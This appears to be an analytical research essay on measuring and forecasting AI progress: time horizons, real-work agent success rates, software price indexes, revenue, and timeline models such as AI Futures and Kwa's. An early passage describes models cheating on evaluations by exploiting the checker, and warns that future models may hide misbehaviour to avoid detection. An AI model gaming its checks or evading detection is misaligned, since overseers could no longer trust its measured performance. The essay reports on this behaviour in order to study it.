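METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol probably wasn't far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That seems a reasonable judgement about the model. But if METR uses the trend to decide whether a measurement is plausible, it can't also use the measurement to test the trend.

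Training can encourage cheating, because a model rewarded for passing a check gets the same reward whether it solves the task or exploits the checker. A single exploit can also make a model appear to succeed at a task it would certainly have failed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis of Goodhart's law suggests that further optimisation becomes harmful because of very large gaps like this between measure and goal.

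METR thinks the rate of cheating depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions as well as on the model. METR can also count only the cheating it detects, and it warns that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection. So a lower rate of detected cheating next year wouldn't by itself make the horizons more reliable.

### How often agents succeed at real work

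Companies can also record how often agents succeed at the work their own staff give them. In September 2026 OpenAI published such figures for its researchers' requests from January to July. An AI system judged whether each request had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the requests by how long they would take a person. OpenAI left out requests whose outcome was uncertain. If those were mostly the messier ones, the published success rates are too high.

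Success rose over the period, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In its November update, OpenAI estimated that the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives OpenAI's figures for answering technical questions (72%) and building environments for training or testing models (29%).

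According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A benchmark that only runs a fixed set of tests would miss many of these mistakes.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company data to estimate the gap between benchmarks and real work. He calculates that the agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. By his estimate, the models' capability scores would predict horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the horizon on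 real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply.

Naam's comparison for OpenAI implies a predicted horizon of about 9 hours (33 × 16 minutes). That figure comes from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's capability index, not from a measurement. According to Naam, the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the 16 minutes, which is still a large gap, but it compares one company's model with another's.

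His claim about growth depends on the success rate he chose. The table shows METR's curve fitted to OpenAI's November figures, assuming a typical length of 2.8 hours for two-to-four-hour tasks and 5.7 hours for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Slope of the curve (α) | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
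| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months and the 80% horizon about every 19 months. The odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, implying little improvement on short tasks. The 80% horizons are extrapolations, because agents succeeded less than half the time at both task lengths. October's value matches Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck, since he started from more detailed data and adjusted it upwards.

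OpenAI's benchmark results suggest faster growth than either row shows. The Russian article reports that an internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or 9.6 points in seven months. By the rule of thumb, that rise should multiply the 80% horizon by 3.8. Naam's claim that real work is improving more slowly than benchmarks therefore looks strong at 80% success and much weaker at 50%.

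Google's figure covers only one period, so it can't show how fast the company's agents are improving. But Google's general conclusion fits Naam's picture. According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development as a whole, although it is automating some parts.

### What explains the gap?

The benchmarks and the companies may base their task lengths on different people. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), task lengths are the times taken by people who knew the field but not the particular task. Someone who works on the same code every day would be faster, by up to ten times according to an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's task lengths are its own researchers' times, a 16-minute task there could equal a METR task of up to 160 minutes. With the full tenfold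 difference, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 3-fold, and the 15-fold gap to 1.5-fold.

Ten is the top of the range, and OpenAI says only that its task lengths are estimates of how long a human would take. When METR used a model to estimate how long its staff's work would have taken by hand, the estimates were usually too long. If OpenAI's estimates have the same bias, its real horizons are even shorter than they look. Still, a constant difference between the two groups of people can't explain why real horizons grew more slowly.

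Real requests are also messier than benchmark tasks, and some are impossible. Impossible requests greatly reduce the horizon at high success rates. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If 15% of requests of every length are impossible, the model has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall, which it can do only for tasks of up to 1 hour. Its 80% horizon therefore falls by three quarters, while its 50% horizon falls by less than a third, to 11.2 hours. Naam tries to correct for this in his adjustment, and he writes that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. But an 80% horizon depends heavily on getting that correction right.

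The choice of tasks affects the growth in the success rate as well as its level. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do as the agents improved. Its September post showed a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring and technical help, two kinds of work at which they succeed most often. A shift towards such work would raise the average even if the agents stayed the same, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%. If the success rates for each kind of work also applied to tasks of two to four hours, 43% of all requests would have to move from the hardest kind (25% success) to the easiest (79%) to produce that rise.

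As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder tasks of the same length. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy three-hour tasks and 20% of hard ones in March, and at 80% and 40% in October. If three quarters of the tasks are easy in March but only a quarter are easy in October, the company's overall success rate is 50% in both months, even though the agents improved by 20 percentage points on both easy and hard tasks.

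Goodhart's law predicts that training will raise benchmark scores faster than it improves real work, so the gap between them will widen over time. OpenAI's figures fit that prediction, but a change in the requests could also explain them. Most of the gap in level probably comes from differences in whose time is counted and how tidy the tasks are. How much training for benchmarks adds to the difference in growth remains unclear. A company could find out by keeping a fixed set of its researchers' past requests, never training on them, and having those researchers judge each new model's work.

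## Prices and revenue as measures of software progress

Customers judge AI on real work when they decide whether it is worth the money, and economists use the prices customers pay to measure progress. When a product of fixed quality gets cheaper in a competitive market, it is usually because sellers have found a cheaper way to produce it. But it is hard to compare prices at fixed quality, because the software on sale this year is rarely the same as last year's.

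### How statisticians price software

Statistical agencies mostly use matched models: they record the price of the same product every month and average the changes. When a better version comes out, this method captures the improvement only if the old version gets cheaper. Suppose a photo editor costs $100, and its maker releases a new version at the same price that buyers consider worth $25 more. The old version will sell only if its price drops to $75, and the agency records the improvement as a 25% fall in price. But if the maker withdraws the old version, the agency has no price drop to record.

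The alternative is a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for quality. Economists fit the equation

ln p = α + βθ + δ_t

to the prices of many products. Here p is a product's price, θ is a measure of its quality, β is the rise in log price for each extra unit of quality, and δ_t shows how expensive a product of given quality is in month t. The quality-adjusted price then changes by

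change in δ = change in average ln p − β × change in average θ.

Suppose each extra unit of quality doubles a product's price, so β = ln 2. If average quality rises by one unit in a year and the average price stays the same, δ falls by ln 2, so the quality-adjusted price has halved. A matched-model index would show no change if every existing product kept its old price.

*Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) describes how the United States measures consumer software prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to build its price index and makes no hedonic adjustment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, uses the same index. The index fell by an average of 5.3% a year for 25 years, then rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026. By May it was 14.5% higher than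 a year earlier, which the Richmond Fed reports was the largest annual rise since the series began in 1977.

The index also covers flash drives, whose prices rose by about 70% in those four months as AI data centres bought up memory chips. Barbarino and colleagues attribute between a tenth and a quarter of the index's rise to such accessories. They subtract the higher figure, which lowers the annual rate from 73% to 52%. But they also estimate that software prices alone rose at 74% a year, so an index without flash drives would have risen about as fast.

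A company may also add AI features to software it sells by subscription and raise the price to cover the computing they use. Customers are then partly paying for more AI, but the index treats the whole increase as inflation.

To see how much quality might matter, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive models from three AI companies on a range of benchmarks and found an average improvement of 39.4% over roughly the same four months. The quality-adjusted price of software would have risen at 31% a year if a quarter of this improvement carried over to ordinary software, but at less than 2% if half did. Nobody has measured this fraction, and the result depends almost entirely on it. The calculation also treats a percentage gain in benchmark scores as an equal percentage gain in quality, which the scores can't justify. Barbarino and colleagues accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy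 for the quality of consumer software and probably give an upper bound.

The two agencies also disagree about how much people spend on software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gave software and accessories a weight of 0.027% in its consumer price index in December 2024, using what households say they spend. The Bureau of Economic Analysis starts from what businesses say they sell, and gives the category a weight of 1.2% in its core index, which excludes food and energy.

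Both methods need a market price, and custom software doesn't have one. A hospital that pays programmers to write its own booking system never sells it, and nobody else sells the same system. Statisticians can estimate its cost from the programmers' wages. But if programmers become twice as productive and their hourly pay stays the same, an index of hourly wages won't change, even though the system costs half as much to write.

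A price index doesn't measure the benefit of a new software function, because the function has no earlier price to compare with. The first program that could turn speech into text entered an index at its launch price, so the index could record only later discounts. Price indexes for AI also miss this benefit, because they can track the price of a level of performance only after some model has reached it.

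### The price of a token and the price of a task

AI companies publish their prices per token, so outsiders can track them. Epoch AI chose a score on a benchmark, found the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price. It repeated this for many scores on six benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

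GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4 beat its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, for $0.12 per million tokens. Those two prices imply a 26-fold fall each year, while the line Epoch AI fitted to all six record low prices gives a 40-fold fall. The fastest falls were measured over short periods. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same questions fell 33-fold in under eight months, and may not have continued to fall so quickly.

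A customer who wants a job done pays for all the tokens it takes:

cost of a task = price per token × tokens per task.

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 50,000 tokens to fix a bug, so the fix costs $0.50. A year later, a new model costs $1 per million tokens but reasons at length and uses a million tokens to fix the same bug. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the cost of the fix has doubled to $1.00 because the new model uses twenty times as many tokens.

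In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of completing a benchmark by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used. For models that offered the best value at their release, they found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They think their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's partly because they counted tokens, and partly because their data start later and include many more models. Counting tokens may not be the main reason, because Epoch AI found that the full cost of running benchmarks fell about as fast as token prices. However, Epoch AI had excluded reasoning models from its token-price analysis because they use so many tokens.

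Only part of the fall in prices comes from AI software progress, because hardware also gets cheaper and competition can force companies to accept lower profits. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which any company can run and which therefore probably sell for close to their running costs. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year. For GPQA Diamond, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their estimate as 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

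These factors multiply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. A threefold gain from software and a 1.49-fold gain from chips would make a task about 4.5 times cheaper. If the task's price fell ninefold, the remaining factor of 2 would have to come from something else, such as lower profit margins.

Even the software factor isn't the same as the gain in training efficiency. A company can spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, for example by training a small model for longer or by distilling a larger one. The price per token would then fall without any new invention. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in the compute needed to run a model takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

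Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as models became larger and reasoned for longer. At a fixed cost, GPQA Diamond scores rose only about half as fast as they did when spending was allowed to grow.

Cost per task can rise without models becoming worse value, because the tasks have also become longer. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen. If a person costs $100 an hour, a model with a one-hour horizon would cost about $3 for a one-hour task, and a model with a ten-hour horizon would cost about $30 for a ten-hour task, which is still about 3% of the cost of a person.

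METR (2026) suggests accounting for spending by drawing a curve for each agent and each person that shows the score they reach for a given amount of money. Researchers can then compare how much an agent and a person each need to spend to reach the same score.

### A price index for the whole market

Most buyers don't switch to the cheapest adequate model every month, so the lowest price can fall much faster than the prices they pay. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a hedonic index from 21,024 list prices, measuring quality by a capability score fitted to many benchmarks.

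Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability also rose, by an amount worth 0.58 a year in log price, so the quality-adjusted price per token fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). A matched-model index of the same market fell by only 7% a year, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They released better models at similar prices, and the index doesn't capture that improvement.

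The table gives the factor by which each measure fell in a year.

| Source | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest tokens at a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 50-fold (9 to 900) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, software's share only | April 2024 to November 2025 | about 3-fold |
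| Zhu, hedonic | Average tokens, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, matched models | Tokens from the same models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

Averaging over the market explains only part of the gap between Zhu's and Epoch AI's estimates. When Zhu followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price still fell only 1.6- or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. Zhu's data also cover a later period, which may explain some of the rest. Half of the fall in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models appeared, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

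Zhu's result also shows how much a price index depends on its quality scale. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that models might have trained on their questions. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it changed the distances between models, and in one version of the index the annual fall in prices shrank from 59% to 32%. Two capability scores can therefore rank models in nearly the same order but produce very different estimates of how fast prices are falling.

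Zhu's three series for the price of a completed task begin in different months and differ on whether it rose or fell. The series starting in April 2025 rises by 0.31 a year in logs, the one from September 2025 rises by 0.79, and the one from March 2026 falls by 0.48. All three intervals include zero, so prices might have risen or fallen in any of these periods. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result in an earlier version. The data are weak because they contain only one token count per model, from July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month.

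This is consistent with the large falls in cost that others have found. Zhu cites an Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman, who estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance by the cheapest route has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on that route. There is fairly good evidence that a fixed task is getting much cheaper for a buyer who shops around, but nobody has shown that the average buyer pays less per task.

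### What revenue measures

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI in their own work, so it reflects qualities that no benchmark covers. But revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and software progress can push the two in opposite directions. If the price of a task falls to a fifth and customers buy five times as many tasks, revenue stays the same even though AI does five times as much work. Revenue can also grow without any progress, as when a company finds four times as many customers for an unchanged model.

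A company's revenue also depends on its market share. If it takes customers from a rival, its revenue rises but the industry's may not. Adding up the whole industry's revenue solves this problem, but subsidies can still distort the total. A company that covers part of its costs with investors' money can charge less than it spends on providing its service, and would lose some customers if it charged the full cost. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The spending figure doesn't separate training from serving customers, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic charges less than its service costs to provide.

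Revenue also depends on what buyers expect. An employer may buy AI subscriptions for all its staff because it expects the tools to improve, or because its competitors have bought them. Its payments then partly reflect a forecast of AI progress, so a forecaster who uses them as evidence of progress is relying on the employer's guess.

The best argument for measuring progress in money is that people care about money directly. Customers who pay for AI give up something else they could have bought, whereas a higher benchmark score has no value in itself. Revenue is also harder than a benchmark score to inflate by training on similar tasks, because customers can cancel if the model fails at their work. Goodhart's law still applies, since companies already have strong incentives to raise revenue and can do it by making it hard to switch to a competitor.

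The usual objection is that revenue lags behind capability, because companies need time to try a new model and reorganise their work around it. A constant lag wouldn't distort the growth rate, but changes in it would show up late. If revenue ran 18 months behind capability and progress sped up in January 2026, revenue wouldn't reflect this until July 2027. A changing lag is worse because it does distort the growth rate. If customers cut their delay from two years to one over the course of a year, that year's revenue would reflect two years of progress, and progress would seem twice as fast as it was.

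Revenue also misses whatever nobody pays for, such as the benefit to people who use free models and the harm to victims of AI-assisted hacking. The most important omission for forecasts anchored on revenue is AI that a company keeps for its own researchers. The unreleased models behind METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed could have accelerated the company's research for months before any customer paid to use them.

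Prices and revenue are probably the best measures of what AI is worth to its buyers, but they are less good at measuring the pace of AI software progress. A price index needs a capability score to hold quality fixed, and revenue doesn't hold quality fixed.

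## How measurement errors change forecasts of AI progress

One way to forecast when AI will reach a milestone is to choose a measure, decide what level of it corresponds to the milestone, and extend the past trend to that level. Errors in the current level, the growth rate and the target level all change the forecast date, but by different amounts.

Time horizons make this easy to see. If a horizon of h hours doubles every T months, it reaches a target of H hours after t months, where

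t = T × log₂(H/h).

Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach one month and three years of full-time work if it doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, or about every 7 months, its original estimate.

| Target | Doublings needed | Months if T = 3.6 | Months if T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 | 24 |
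| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 31 | 60 |

If all the human task times were 2.3 times too long, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered, the true horizon would be 7 hours. Both targets would then be 1.2 doublings further away, which would delay both dates by about 4 months at the faster rate or 8 months at the slower one. An error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets. If horizons double every 4 months instead of every 3.6, the work-month target is reached 1.4 months later and the three-work-year target 3.4 months later.

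Data on horizons cannot settle which horizon a forecaster should use as the target. A forecaster who thinks AI needs a horizon of three work-years to replace a company's engineers, rather than one work-month, adds 19 months to the forecast at the faster rate and 36 months at the slower one.

In its original study, METR extrapolated from the long-run trend that horizons would reach a work-month in 2030. If the best models already had a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026, horizons would reach a work-month in spring 2028 even at the slow doubling time.

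A forecast's starting point also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check (the author had expected 4 times) and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then correspond to 320 hours on the easily checked tasks, well over a work-month, but only 5 to 8 hours on the companies' tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap is about 20 months of progress.

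The choice of success rate can change a forecast even more. In the curves fitted earlier to OpenAI's records of real research tasks, the 50% horizon was 2.2 hours in October and doubling every five months, so it would reach a work-month in about two and a half years. The 80% horizon was 16 minutes and doubling every 19 months, so it would take almost 15 years. Each forecast rests on only two readings, from March and October, so neither deserves much confidence.

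### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses a more elaborate model to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters choose the time horizon they think such a system would need, and the model converts it into a required amount of effective compute. The model then simulates how quickly companies reach that amount as their staff and computing power grow and AI speeds up their research.

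The model also allows for doubling times that change. Suppose each doubling takes q times as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take

t = T × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q).

Starting from 16 hours with T = 3.6 months, the forecasts are:

| Target | q = 0.9 | q = 1 | q = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 11 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| Three work-years | 21 months | 31 months | 45 months |

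With q = 0.9, infinitely many doublings would take 3.6/0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length within three years. There is a reasonable argument that something like this must happen eventually, because an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on the length of its tasks. But q = 0.9 and q = 1.1 give almost the same forecast for the next year, so it is hard to tell from recent data which is closer to the truth.

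The AI Futures model applies a similar factor to the effective compute that each doubling requires. Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this factor alone can move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the factor's value.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how such a forecast combines judgement with data. In April the forecasters lowered their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and cut the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the simple formula, starting from 16 hours, these changes shorten the wait from 47 months to 30.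 Between 7 and 9 of those 17 months come from the new target, which is a judgement about what an automated coder needs.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered it unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they added two other ways of setting the target, revenue and coding uplift, and preferred uplift. They estimated how fast uplift minus 1 doubles, then extended the trend to the uplift that an automated coder would provide. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 gives the scale a true zero.

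Suppose that AI makes coders 1.5 times as fast today, that an automated coder would make them 9 times as fast, and that this uplift minus 1 doubles every six months. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 0.5 to 8, which takes four doublings, or two years. If coders have exaggerated and their true uplift is 1.25, it takes five doublings, or two and a half years. Even a large exaggeration changes this forecast fairly little, provided that people exaggerate by a similar amount every year.

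### The November update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the forecasts much further on 10 November, five days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

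They now forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which they define roughly as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. The table gives the dates from five of their methods.

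| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

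Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Their largest single source of evidence is METR's report. Several of the methods draw on that report or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five independent measurements would be.

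The February date comes from keeping only the model's unlikely fast simulations, which in effect treats the speedup of 1.7 as known. A forecaster could instead weigh the measurement against the earlier expectation. If the earlier expectation was 1.25 and the two are equally uncertain, averaging their logarithms gives a speedup of √(1.25 × 1.7), or about 1.46. But a result so unlikely under the model is evidence that the model was wrong, and a wrong model shouldn't lower the estimate much. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast became slower.

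The forecast from Anthropic's ratings depends heavily on the shape of the trend line. The share of research work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If we treat February's share as 1%, a straight line reaches 90% about 15 months after August. A logistic curve, the usual choice for a share that can't pass 100%, reaches it in 5.5 months. February's share could also have been 0.1%, in which case the straight line hardly changes but the logistic curve reaches 90% in 3.3 months.

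Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, also extrapolates from these ratings. He forecasts near-full automation, plausibly by the end of 2027, and notes that other methods agree. But even if Claude led 90% of the work, that wouldn't make it a superhuman researcher, because people would still approve and correct what it does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that having AI judge AI's work is risky.

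### A forecast without time horizons

Kwa's alternative to the AI Futures model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons at all. It assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate is

f = σ(v × ln(E/E₅₀)),

where E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v sets how quickly more effective compute turns into more automation. Progress also depends on labour and computing power, with diminishing returns. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research and development in 2032.

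Kwa names two main uncertainties, how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks. We can see the size of both by holding growth constant. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the factor could be about a thousand or about 240 million. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, as he assumes until 2029, the time this takes is:

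| Annual gain in software efficiency | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 5-fold (Kwa's assumption) | 2.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 5.9 years |

Assuming that efficiency grows 10-fold rather than 3-fold a year changes the forecast date by 1 to 3.5 years, while the uncertainty about v changes it by about 4 to 6 years. The two errors can also cancel. If a forecaster calculates v from the rise in automation over the past two years, overestimating efficiency growth leads them to underestimate v, and the forecast stays the same.

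METR's note makes several deliberately conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the work. Kwa still concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone slows it on purpose. But his model is hard to check against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### Why an expert panel gives much later dates

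For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was then mid-2028, about 22 years before the experts' date for AGI.

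These forecasts are about different things. An automated coder only has to replace the software engineers at one company, while the panel's AGI has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, so a panellist with the median answers gives it only about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050.

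The AI Futures forecasters have also predicted something much closer to the panel's AGI, an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November they gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The harder definition adds perhaps a year to their forecast, so more than 20 of the 22 years would come from disagreement about the pace of progress. Some of that disagreement may be because the panel answered six months before METR's report.

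But the harder definition adds so little time only because Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to master everything else quickly. Someone who doesn't expect this might predict an automated coder in 2032 and the panel's AGI in 2050. The difference in definitions would then account for 18 of the 22 years. To find out how much the two groups disagree, someone would have to ask both when they expect the same milestones.

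The Institute has also reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a limited reason to expect earlier dates than the panel's, because benchmark scores can rise faster than performance on real work.

### Returns to software research

Whether automated researchers would speed up progress further depends on the returns to software research. This is the number r of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the company does research twice as fast, so it takes

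q = 2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. If r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r = 2, each takes 0.71 times as long as the one before and progress accelerates, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and the feedback loop fizzles out.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth in log efficiency by the growth in log research effort. If cumulative effort doubles every year, r is log₂ of the factor by which efficiency grows each year. The table shows r calculated this way for several figures from the efficiency estimates discussed earlier.

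| Efficiency gain credited to research | Annual gain | r | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's best guess for leading models | 10 | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| The 2024 estimate | 3 | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| The same, minus a 63% annual gain from larger training runs | 1.84 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Patel and Han, newer text and recipes | 1.57 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Patel and Han, newer recipes only | 1.24 | 0.31 | 4.7 |

Replacing an efficiency growth factor of 3 with 10 multiplies r by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho says the correction should raise estimates of r "several-fold". That claim seems too strong if the measure of research effort stays the same. Ho isn't sure that efficiency grew at the faster rate before the recent expansion of post-training.

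Crediting part of the gain to larger training runs lowers r. The 63% comes from Gundlach's example of models that increasingly outperformed an older design because developers trained them with more compute each year. Subtracting that 63% from the 2024 estimate changes the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. If Ho's figure of 10 is right, r is still 2.6 after the same correction.

Research effort has no natural unit either. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the number of human researchers as a proxy. If cumulative effort grows by 50% a year instead of doubling, every r in the table rises by 71%, and the value in the middle row goes from 0.88 to 1.5. An error in counting researchers could therefore also change whether the model predicts an explosion.

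Forethought, a research organisation, finds that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which implies that r is above 1. It concludes that the first AI systems able to automate AI research fully could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power. It assumes that efficiency doubles about every 6 months, midway between the 8 months training efficiency takes to double and the roughly 4 months the price of running models takes to halve. Forethought acknowledges that cheaper hardware and lower profits also reduced the price, but thinks software accounts for the great majority of the fall. Gundlach and Lynch's later work on prices suggests that software accounted for only half to two thirds of it, measured in logarithms.

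Forethought considers two further obstacles. Companies would have a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, and training each new model can take months. It argues that more efficient software would let both experiments and training runs use less computing power and finish sooner.

Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he thought before studying the evidence. His main reason is that some of the best inventions help mostly at large scale, so researchers would need larger training runs to find or exploit them. He still gives roughly a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year. Progress from better data might avoid this bottleneck, since automated researchers could perhaps keep building better training tasks without larger runs.

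METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, which is some evidence against a very tight bottleneck. But this finding doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, which is the case that matters for r.

### When a measure triggers a decision

Companies have started to tie safety commitments to these estimates. Rodriguez describes the threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy as the point where its AI speeds up research enough that two years of progress happen in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

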